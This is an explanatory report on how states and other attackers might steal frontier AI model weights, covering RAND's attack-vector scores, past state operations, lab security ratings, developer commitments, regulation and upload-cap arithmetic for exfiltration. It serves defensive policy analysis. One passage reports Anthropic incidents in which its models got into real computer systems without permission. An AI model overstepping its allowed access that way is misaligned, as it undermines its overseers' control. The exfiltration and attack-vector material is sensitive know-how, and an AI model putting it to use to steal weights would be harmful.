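A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80 percent. Each score applies to a single operation of the given class against a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defences. Where a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, the experts had to assume that the company has that defence.

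An attempt counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights. Running code on a machine from which the attacker can move towards the weights counts, even if several barriers remain, but running code on an employee's laptop that gives no useful access doesn't.

A theft usually takes several such steps. If p₁ is the chance that the first step works, p₂ the chance that the second works once the first has, and so on, then one operation succeeds with probability

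P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the border between a score of 4 and a 5, P is only 33 percent. Defences better than SL1 would lower it further. Repeated attempts raise the total risk, because the chance that at least one of k independent operations succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. If each operation had only a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is 64 percent. Real operations are not independent, since a failed attempt can alert the laboratory and a defence that stops one may stop them all. But leading cyber powers run many OC4 operations, so a low chance of success for each one does not guarantee a low total risk.

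The scores also cover willingness, because the experts had to judge whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker could use it, and whether the attacker would use it despite the risks and other downsides if the theft required it. Willingness hardly matters for most kinds of hacking, but it is the most important question for military takeover because a strong army could almost certainly occupy an ordinary company's building.

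If a military takeover would succeed nine times in ten, its score of 2 for OC5 implies a chance of roughly 22 to 44 percent that the state would send the troops, given that it had already made the theft a top priority and needed a takeover to achieve it. That is surprisingly high, and the coarse scale may be partly responsible. The lowest score covers everything from zero to 20 percent, so an expert could not distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in six.

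### What the experts thought each class could do

These twelve vectors include at least one from each of RAND's nine categories.

| Attack vector | Category | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | Stolen credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using known flaws in software that nobody has updated | Unauthorised code | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
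| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | Unauthorised code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | Bypassing the main defences | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the company buys | Supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Human intelligence | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | Human intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
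| Crossing an air gap | Access to data or networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Working out weights from a model's answers | AI-specific | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Planting a backdoor in an access control system | Undermining access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Armed break-in | Physical access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Physical access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Social engineering needs hardly any resources. The experts gave even an amateur about a 50% chance of some success with it, and professional criminals do it about as well as states. A criminal gang may buy one or two zero-days, but a government can use the law to collect a large stock of them. Nevo and colleagues cite a Chinese law that requires people who find software flaws to report them to the state, and a formal American process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for use.

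Nine of the 38 vectors get the top score of 5 at OC4, and 20 do at OC5. Six vectors score two points higher at OC5 than at OC4: crossing air gaps, defeating electronic locks and cameras, armed break-in, planting candidates, gaining leverage over a whole organisation, and getting access that the organisation itself approves. Of these, only crossing air gaps is mainly about computer networks. In the experts' view, a state that makes a theft its top priority improves less at hacking, where it was already strong, than at gaining access through people or physical entry.

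Nevo and colleagues count eight vectors that are likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though their table has nine. Four are not covered by the last five rows above or the planted candidate: side channels (reading secrets from signals that equipment leaks, such as power use), breaking into protected hardware, defeating electronic locks and cameras, and leverage over an organisation.

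Crossing an air gap is again excluded from the rows above because it already scores 2 for OC3, which leaves nine rows. Of these nine, the one not counted is probably military takeover, the only one that still scores 1 at OC4.

Calling attacks that score 1 "out of reach" is also an overstatement. RAND's example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, where thieves who seem to have been ordinary criminals overpowered a guard and took servers. Anthropic has reported applicants with false identities, which suggests that planting job candidates is also possible in practice.

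### Operations that states have carried out

The scores lean heavily on precedent, and the precedents for states come from targets other than frontier models.

| Operation | Target | Time before discovery | Suspected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz | At least two and a half years, to June 2010 | United States and Israel |
| SolarWinds | A software supplier and, through it, US agencies and companies | About 15 months, to December 2020 | Russia |
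| Microsoft signing key | Email accounts at 22 organisations | About a month, to June 2023; date of the key's theft unknown | China |
| F5 | Development systems of an American network equipment maker | Reportedly at least a year, to August 2025 | China, according to press reports |
| Malware for air-gapped networks | Isolated networks in many countries | Often several years | Various |

Stuxnet was a program that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it disabled about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. Nevo and colleagues cite reporting that a mechanic carried the infection in, and note that the program used at least four zero-days. A small security firm in Belarus found it while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computers. Stuxnet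 is good evidence that a state can get into an isolated and closely guarded site. It is weaker evidence that a state can get terabytes out of one, because sabotage only requires getting a small program in.

The SolarWinds attackers hid their code in an update to a widely used program for managing networks. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the attackers went further into only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. Those affected included Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA, which helps defend the US government's networks. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation only after becoming a victim itself. An AI laboratory also runs software from many suppliers and can't inspect all of it. The experts gave this kind of attack a 5 for both OC4 and OC5.

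In 2023, hackers who Microsoft says are based in China used a stolen signing key to read other people's email. A signing key is a short secret that an online service uses to confirm that logins are genuine, so anyone who has it can forge them. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and the department's staff discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had still not established by then how the hackers got the key. The theft is worrying for AI laboratories because the key was so small. Limits on large transfers may protect a file of weights, but they don't protect the small secrets that control access to it.

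F5 makes equipment that directs and protects traffic on large networks. In October 2025 it announced that a state's hackers had spent a long time in its development systems and had copied some source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. F5 had known for two months, but the Justice Department had allowed it to delay the announcement under the same national security exception that now applies to Anthropic. Of the operations in the table, this one most resembles the theft of weights, because the attackers stayed in a technology company's engineering systems and copied code from its core product. However, a frontier model is far larger than source code, so copying one might have exposed the attackers sooner.

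Nevo and colleagues cite a count by the security firm ESET, which identified 17 families of malware in 15 years that were built to reach air-gapped networks. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Many ran for years before anyone detected them, and almost half could receive commands as well as send data out. The small number of families fits the experts' view that an OC4 operation would find it hard to cross an air gap (a score of 2) and an OC5 operation would be likely to succeed (a score of 4).

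Some operations last much longer. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and they read the messages of dozens of countries for decades. Zero-days can also go undetected for years. A 2017 RAND study found that the median time between an attacker's discovery of a flaw and its detection by someone else was five years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the mean was 6.9 years. Chinese groups have several times obtained flaws that the NSA was keeping secret, years before those flaws became public.

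The scale of state hacking is easier to document than its success rate. According to leaked documents cited by Nevo and colleagues, American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The appendix to the 2024 study lists hundreds of successful attacks of every kind, but there is no matching list of failures. The successes prove that such attacks are possible, but showing that they work four times in five would also require knowing how often attackers tried and gave up, which only the attackers know.

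### Where the experts split

Experts differed little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual routes into networks, where few academics do research and few attackers operate. They disagreed especially about side channels and large stocks of zero-days. On AI-specific attacks, most agreed that nobody really knew.

The deepest disagreement was between experts who thought SL3 was enough against any attacker and those who thought nothing could seriously hinder OC5. If either group is right, the costly measures of SL4 and SL5 are a waste. If the second group is right, a government that fears theft would have to rely on deterrence or on not building the model.

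Past operations give some support to both views. The Microsoft case supports the first, because better key management and monitoring might have prevented it. Stuxnet supports the second, because it got into an Iranian plant despite isolation and guards. Neither case is conclusive. Stuxnet's success there does not show that an attack would succeed against a laboratory with eight independent layers of defence, and preventable intrusions show only that attackers use easy ways in while they exist. Nobody has publicly tested a complete SL5 system against an OC5 attacker.

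Even if no defence stops every OC5 operation, a good one can probably limit a state to attacking only a few targets this way. It can force the attacker to take more time, use up rare zero-days and involve more people, each of whom may make a mistake.

The experts also disagreed about how many employees should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure them without cutting the number to the low tens, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts had a similarly heated debate over limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The most controversial measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity and company culture. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at the companies that would bear that harm, so some of the disagreement may have been more about the burden of security than about the attackers.

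### How far to trust the numbers

Averages can hide this kind of split, since a group divided between 1 and 5 can produce the same score as five experts who all answer 3. This may have happened with the score for working out weights from a model's answers. The table shows a 3 for OC5, but opinions ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. A 3 stands for even odds, which perhaps none of the experts believed.

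Nevo and colleagues give other reasons besides secrecy why their scores may be too low. Attackers surely have methods the experts had never heard of. Outsiders also tend to judge an attack by its full price. They might assume that few would pay $500,000 for a way into a popular web browser, but a state that already owns one can use it again for almost nothing.

The scores may also be too high. The imagined victim has only SL1 defences, so the scores exaggerate what an attacker could do against a better-protected laboratory. Experts who cite secret operations can't show their evidence, and officials whose job is to warn about foreign spies may overrate them. It is hard to say whether the scores are too high or too low overall. The ranking of the vectors is probably more reliable than the individual numbers, and the scores for OC1 to OC3, on which the experts agreed much more, are more reliable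 than those for states.

The scores also reflect conditions in mid-2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including all five AI-specific ones. One of these, distillation, scored 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5. According to the American agencies, Chinese companies began distilling American models on an industrial scale within months, without needing anything like an OC5 operation. The distillation scores now look too low, though the experts may have had in mind a closer copy than those companies got.

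### When the target is knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's approach to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained a year's insights could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the chips, which matters to a country that can't buy enough of them.

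Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts marked each vector as feasible or not for each attacker class, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. This score mostly measures agreement. If every expert thinks an attack has a 60 percent chance of success and marks it feasible, it will score near the top. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those of 2024, and the newer report does not update the old scores for weights.

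It lists 44 attack vectors. The six new ones include former employees who take their knowledge to a competitor, strangers who draw out researchers in friendly conversation, and hidden microphones. None of these could carry terabytes of weights, but an important idea may fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

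Spies have long used hidden listening devices. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not find it until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. If the prosecutors' account is right, the recorder that OpenAI's staff found in September 2026, about ten weeks after RAND published the report, was a crude example of the same method.

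Human intelligence worried the participants most, although only three of the 20 were specialists in it. They rated some attacks as feasible even for amateurs, such as those exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing the knowledge so that no single employee has all of it. At the highest level, they would ban remote work on the protected insights, restrict travel and possibly house researchers on site.

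Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, but those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered such measures essential against states. The 2024 study does not report whether its experts were split in the same way. It would not be surprising if they were, because former intelligence officers know of attacks that left no traces on computers, which people who investigate hacking would not have seen.

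Military takeover is still on the list in 2026, and the researchers' coding guide describes it as a low-probability, high-impact scenario. Force would work less well for taking insights than for taking weights, because much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Soldiers who occupy a building get the code and documents stored there, but the people may have left or may refuse to help.

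## How well the leading laboratories are defended

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out criminals but not a leading state's hackers. It rated both companies at or just below SL3, the security level RAND designed to stop OC3 attackers, such as crime syndicates and less skilled insiders. If the rating is right, both companies are exposed to OC4 operations, which are standard for leading state groups.

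### The December rating

The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters repeated the story but could not verify it, and neither company immediately answered the agency's questions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Other outlets that carried the rating also relied on the Financial Times, so all the coverage rests on one report.

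Two former officials have criticised OpenAI's and Anthropic's security on the record. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She also saw a mismatch between what they say about risk and what they spend on security, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

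Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments. By Faisal's account, the company said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can read a company's policies, talk to former employees and study past incidents, but cannot check whether somebody left a copy of the weights on an unguarded server.

RAND's lack of access makes its rating less certain, but doesn't suggest that the rating is too low. A single gap that RAND couldn't see would be enough to lower the level, while a hidden strength would raise it only if it offset a weakness RAND had counted. Outside assessors of a secretive company may therefore overrate its security about as easily as they underrate it.

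Whether the companies are at SL3 or just below it matters little for theft by a leading state, since SL3 would not reliably stop an OC4 operation. It matters more for theft by criminals and ordinary insiders.

### Anthropic's description of its own defences

Anthropic's documents are broadly consistent with the rating. According to Faisal, the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. In such a chain, each flaw gives the attacker the access needed to use the next one. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard.

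Anthropic's admission is fairly strong evidence, because a company gains little by exaggerating its own weakness to customers. Its remark about other developers is weaker evidence, since it can't inspect their networks. "Out of scope" means that Anthropic does not claim its defences would stop these attackers, not that it ignores them. A state that relied on known flaws or ordinary phishing might still fail.

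A thief could now take a much more capable model than Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricts Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking abilities. The security blog rud.is (2026) points out that the two models have identical weights and that Fable 5 only has broader filters around it. Someone who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5, and could run it without the filters.

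The August report also describes gaps in monitoring. According to rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitoring, which checks records of AI use after the fact, does not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. When contractors obtained a key to restricted models in spring 2026, the route was open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took weights. Anthropic seems to respond quickly once it knows about an intrusion, but a state would try to avoid detection.

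Self-reports like this one contain details that no outsider could supply, but the company chooses what to include. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, and counts the report as moderately good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't check whether anything worse was omitted, and some secrecy about defences is legitimate because attackers read the reports too.

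### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic makes its security promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, required models at the company's third safety level, ASL-3, to be protected well enough that a state could not steal their weights without significant expense. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category, and the similarity of its name to RAND's SL3 is mostly a coincidence.

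On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the promise by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the scope of ASL-3 security. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

A larger change followed in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the parts that bear on theft come to roughly this:

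| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
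| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Experimental projects on security against the best-resourced attackers; full logs of critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats | Roughly SL4, so that theft does not help even users backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic would consider the last threshold reached if its models could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also do so if the pace of AI progress doubled and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase.

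SL4 looks too low for that threshold. RAND defines it as enough to stop most standard operations by leading states, but defending against their few top-priority operations requires SL5. A government might make stealing a model that can automate AI research one of those priorities. Anthropic allows for stronger or weaker protection depending on who the most capable plausible attackers are, so it might ask for more than SL4 in practice, but the table of recommendations does not include SL5 at any threshold.

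The company's one firmer promise is to delay development if it has or will soon have such a model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until the company can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Such evidence about competitors would be hard to get in a close race, so the promise may never apply.

Some of the newer commitments go further than the old ones. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and recommends that, for the most capable models, companies adopt controls that would restrict even their chief executives. These measures improve oversight and may catch insiders, but they do not replace the dropped promise about states. Anthropic also describes the items in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

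### What the other developers promise

The frameworks that four other large American developers published in 2025 vary in how directly they deal with states.

| Developer and date | Protection against theft | Position on states | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Layered controls and independent audits for models with "High" capability | No stated target | It may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
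| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that automate it | Covered where SL4 applies | Recommendations whose value depends on other developers doing the same |
| Meta, February 2025 | Access only for a small group of experts if a model reaches the highest risk level | No stated target | Protection as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
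| xAI, August 2025 | Enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | Not included | None stated for this promise |

Google DeepMind made its framework more specific in 2025 by tying it to RAND's levels, which gives outsiders something to check. xAI said in a February draft that it intended to stop non-state thieves, and in August it said its protections were in place. OpenAI loosened its framework by adding the clause about competitors, although it promised to announce any adjustment made under that clause and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

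None of the five companies unconditionally promises to stop a determined state. The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the other companies' defences are harder to judge. Google may have an advantage because it has defended its own data centres against states for decades, but in the Ding case it still missed an insider for months.

### Audits and attempted break-ins

In an audit, independent specialists get inside access and compare a laboratory's defences with a standard. An audit could settle much of the dispute between RAND and Anthropic. Anthropic lists audits among the measures behind its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI's framework also calls for them. An audit's value to outsiders depends on who chose the auditor, which systems the auditor saw and how much of the result becomes public.

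The outside reviews in Anthropic's policy cover its procedures and risk reports but don't involve inspecting its network. About once a year, the company commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, which it says will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass by publishing every required document on time, even if its servers were easy to break into. Anthropic also promises an external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers its most capable class of models. This review is useful because the reviewer sees the nearly complete report and judges its reasoning.

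Attempted break-ins test the defences more directly. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that someone did this in September 2026 as part of a bug-hunting programme. Companies run these programmes so that friendly hackers find flaws before hostile ones do. A successful break-in proves that there was a gap, but a gap in a product may not give access to the weights. Failed attempts are only weak evidence that the defences would stop a state, because few bug hunters have anything like the resources of an OC4 operation.

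An audit combined with a long, well-funded mock attack would be the best evidence that a laboratory had reached SL4, but no laboratory has published the results of such a test. The case for putting OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3 rests on outside judgement and, for Anthropic, on the company's own admissions. The rating is probably about right for Anthropic, because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and still agree. It is less certain for OpenAI because it rests on outside judgement alone.

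### Former spies and closed offices

Both companies have tightened security at their offices. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and restricts access to parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI also keeps private meeting rooms separate from those open to visitors, with different access rules for each, according to Constantin. In August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on its board.

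Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These measures mainly address insiders and eavesdropping, and they probably protect conversations and research ideas better than they protect weights. Turnstiles, for example, don't stop an intruder who is already in the network. Experienced counterintelligence officers could help more, because they know how states approach and pressure employees. But hiring a retired NSA director doesn't give a company access to the messages the NSA intercepts, and an advisory council has no control over servers.

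The recorder at OpenAI could be a sign of either weak or strong security. Someone hid it in an executive meeting room more than a year after Mahairas arrived, but staff found it after about two days, probably sooner than most companies would have.

### What SL4 and SL5 would require

According to Mehta, Rosen says the laboratories would next need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can access. Each of these steps would change how researchers work.

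On an isolated network, a researcher can't download a software library directly, ask an online AI tool for help or log in from home. New code and data have to pass through a crossing point where staff or software inspect them. Classified facilities often use a device there that lets data flow in only one direction, so results have to leave by another inspected route, where hardware limits how much can pass. An hour's delay at each crossing would seriously slow a team that runs thousands of experiments and changes its code all day.

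Limiting access has a similar effect. Today, an engineer who wants to know why a model behaves strangely might load it and examine its internals. Under SL4, the engineer would have to use a narrow interface that allows only certain queries about the weights and doesn't reveal them. Somebody has to build that interface in advance, when researchers often don't know what they will want to ask.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from people who control the machines. The weights remain encrypted on disk and in transit, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the computer's administrator cannot read. Laboratories depend on chipmakers for this, because they can't add a protected area to a finished chip. In October 2025, a group that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000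 of equipment to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so laboratories still need guards and locked server cages.

Control over suppliers may be the least orderly part of the laboratories' defenses. The laboratories rent computing from cloud companies, buy chips and network equipment, and pay outside firms to label data and test models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, which the company disclosed in July 2026, in which its models got into real computer systems without permission. One cause was a mistake in setting up an outside firm's testing environment. Nobody stole anything from Anthropic in these cases, but the same sort of mistake could let an intruder in.

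SL5 requires eight independent layers of defence, and the word "independent" matters more than the number. Suppose an attacker has a chance f of getting through any one layer, and there are n layers. Suppose also that there is a chance c that a single event opens all of them at once, for example because the attacker recruits an administrator who controls the whole system. The chance of getting through is then

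P = c + (1 − c) × fⁿ

If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting past each layer and the layers share no weakness, the chance of getting past all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four, and 0.4 percent with eight. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a shared weakness that defeats every layer at once, those chances rise to 29, 11 and 5.4 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why SL5 includes intrusive rules about people as well as more barriers. After the first few layers, most of the remaining risk comes from weaknesses the layers share. A ninth layer would therefore hardly reduce the risk, but it might help to ensure that no single administrator can open every layer.

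RAND's description of SL5 leaves many of these design choices open. For example, a company could claim eight layers by counting two similar login systems separately. The detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* could settle such questions, but companies would still have to do the harder work of building the system and letting a capable opponent attack it.

SL5 does not require isolation for the copies that serve customers, so it works best for a model that the company uses only internally. Isolating an internal copy of a model like Mythos 5 would be of limited use, because a public product has the same weights and many copies of them run elsewhere.

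### Whether a company can do this alone

Like RAND, Anthropic thinks a company would probably need a government's help to reach the highest level. In February 2026, looking back on its first policy, Anthropic wrote that it had recognised in 2023 that strong protection against misuse by state-level actors would likely be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time such protection became necessary, governments would see the danger and help provide it.

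Money is probably not the main obstacle to better security. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026. About 2.5 percent of that would match the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation. Government intelligence and expertise are harder to buy. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the American government to give laboratories classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. A government can also check job applicants against intelligence files. American intelligence agencies routinely use lie-detector tests, which the law bars most private employers from using on their staff.

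Government help would not guarantee security, however. On the day of the Financial Times report, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to breach sensitive CIA and FBI networks. The Jerusalem Post notes that Reuters could not verify that report either. If it is true, even the agencies that might advise the laboratories have trouble keeping states out of their own networks.

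The other objection to going it alone is about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put strong protections in place while others went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. If strict isolation slowed a company's work by 20 percent, a six-month lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month and be gone after two and a half years. If isolation halved its speed, the lead would last one year.

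The argument is strong, but theft can end a lead much faster than slower development can. A rival state that copies the weights matches the stolen model within a day, and it also benefits from the time the laboratory saved by accepting weaker security. A company that worries about less careful developers should worry especially about them stealing its best model. How far this risk outweighs the lost speed depends on how likely theft is and how much SL4 or SL5 would reduce that likelihood, and nobody has good numbers for either.

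Every company in the race can also make this argument. Each can say that it would accept stricter security if the others did, and then none of them does. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and proposes that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers, ideally through national rules that governments try to harmonise. Until then, independent bodies could review the companies' arguments under voluntary standards. Neuberger's call for a legal requirement follows the same logic, since a rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

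A national rule would still leave out foreign developers. American companies might slow down while Chinese ones did not, though China would also find it harder to copy the American models. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible common regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. That is plausible for two American companies, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China trusting each other's intelligence services to the same extent.

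The difficulty of reaching SL5 is a poor excuse for falling short of SL3, which a rich company can reach without classified intelligence or new kinds of chips. There is a case for leaving SL5 to a joint effort with governments while expecting each laboratory to close the nearer gaps itself.

### What current rules demand

The binding rules on weight security are recent, and they mostly regulate what companies disclose or how they manage risk.

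| Rule | Main duty concerning weights | Level demanded against states | Reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights | None specified | Only if it results in death or bodily injury; normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | None specified | Within 72 hours for incidents that qualify |
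| EU AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | None specified | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply | Set a security goal and take measures to meet it | Only if the company counts states among the attackers it expects | Within five days for a serious breach, including theft of weights |

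California's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The reporting rule does not cover the most likely form of state theft, in which an intelligence service quietly copies a model and uses it for research. Because nobody would be injured, the laboratory would have no duty under this law to report the theft to California.

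The law also makes a company liable for breaking its own published framework. This gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to promise less, because a promise to stop criminals is much easier to keep than a promise to stop states. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so failing to meet the policy's more ambitious recommendations would not by itself break the law.

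The European code is more detailed. Companies that follow it must keep a register of every device and place that holds weights, encrypt the weights and guard against insiders. They must also say which attackers they mean to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A draft from March 2025 named SL3 as the minimum, but the final version, in July, dropped the reference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, but the act still applies to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

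None of these rules requires more than "adequate" protection, and regulators decide what counts as adequate. A regulator could reasonably decide that a model with dangerous abilities needs protection against states, but Anthropic has said that no frontier developer has such protection. The American government came closest to a binding federal rule in January 2025, when the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal that May, two days before companies would have had to comply.

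## Measurements of data theft and of AI as a hacking tool

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out of the data centre, and a frontier model is a very large file. Developers can therefore slow a theft by limiting how much data the hardware that links the servers to the outside world can send each day. The limit holds even if the thief controls every server behind that hardware.

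### How long a theft takes

The number of days a thief needs is

T = M / (k × u)

where M is the size of the file, k is how many times smaller the thief can make it, and u is the amount of outgoing data the thief can use each day. As an illustration, take a 2-terabyte file and a cap that leaves a thief 20 gigabytes a day. The theft takes 100 days, and tenfold compression cuts that to 10.

Longer thefts give defenders more chances to notice. If they have a chance p of noticing on any given day, a theft that takes T days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1 percent, again an invented number, a thief has a 37 percent chance of remaining undetected for 100 days and a 90 percent chance of remaining undetected for 10.

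In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt proposed such upload caps and gave them about a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Karvonen calculated that leaking 2 terabytes would take 2,000 days if one gigabyte of traffic a day went unfiltered. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic as part of its ASL-3 protections in 2025. It wrote that it expected "over time" to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that it had not reached them yet.

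A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by a researcher in this field, roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. On those figures, a cap set at normal traffic would delay a thief by about a day. A commenter on the post put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting traffic per data centre, so the delay could be shorter or longer.

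The one-day figure is a worst case because the thief would have to use the whole allowance. Customers would get no answers, and someone would surely notice within minutes. A thief who wants to stay hidden can take only a small share, such as the 20 gigabytes in the example above, which is two percent of a terabyte.

### Compressing the text and compressing the weights

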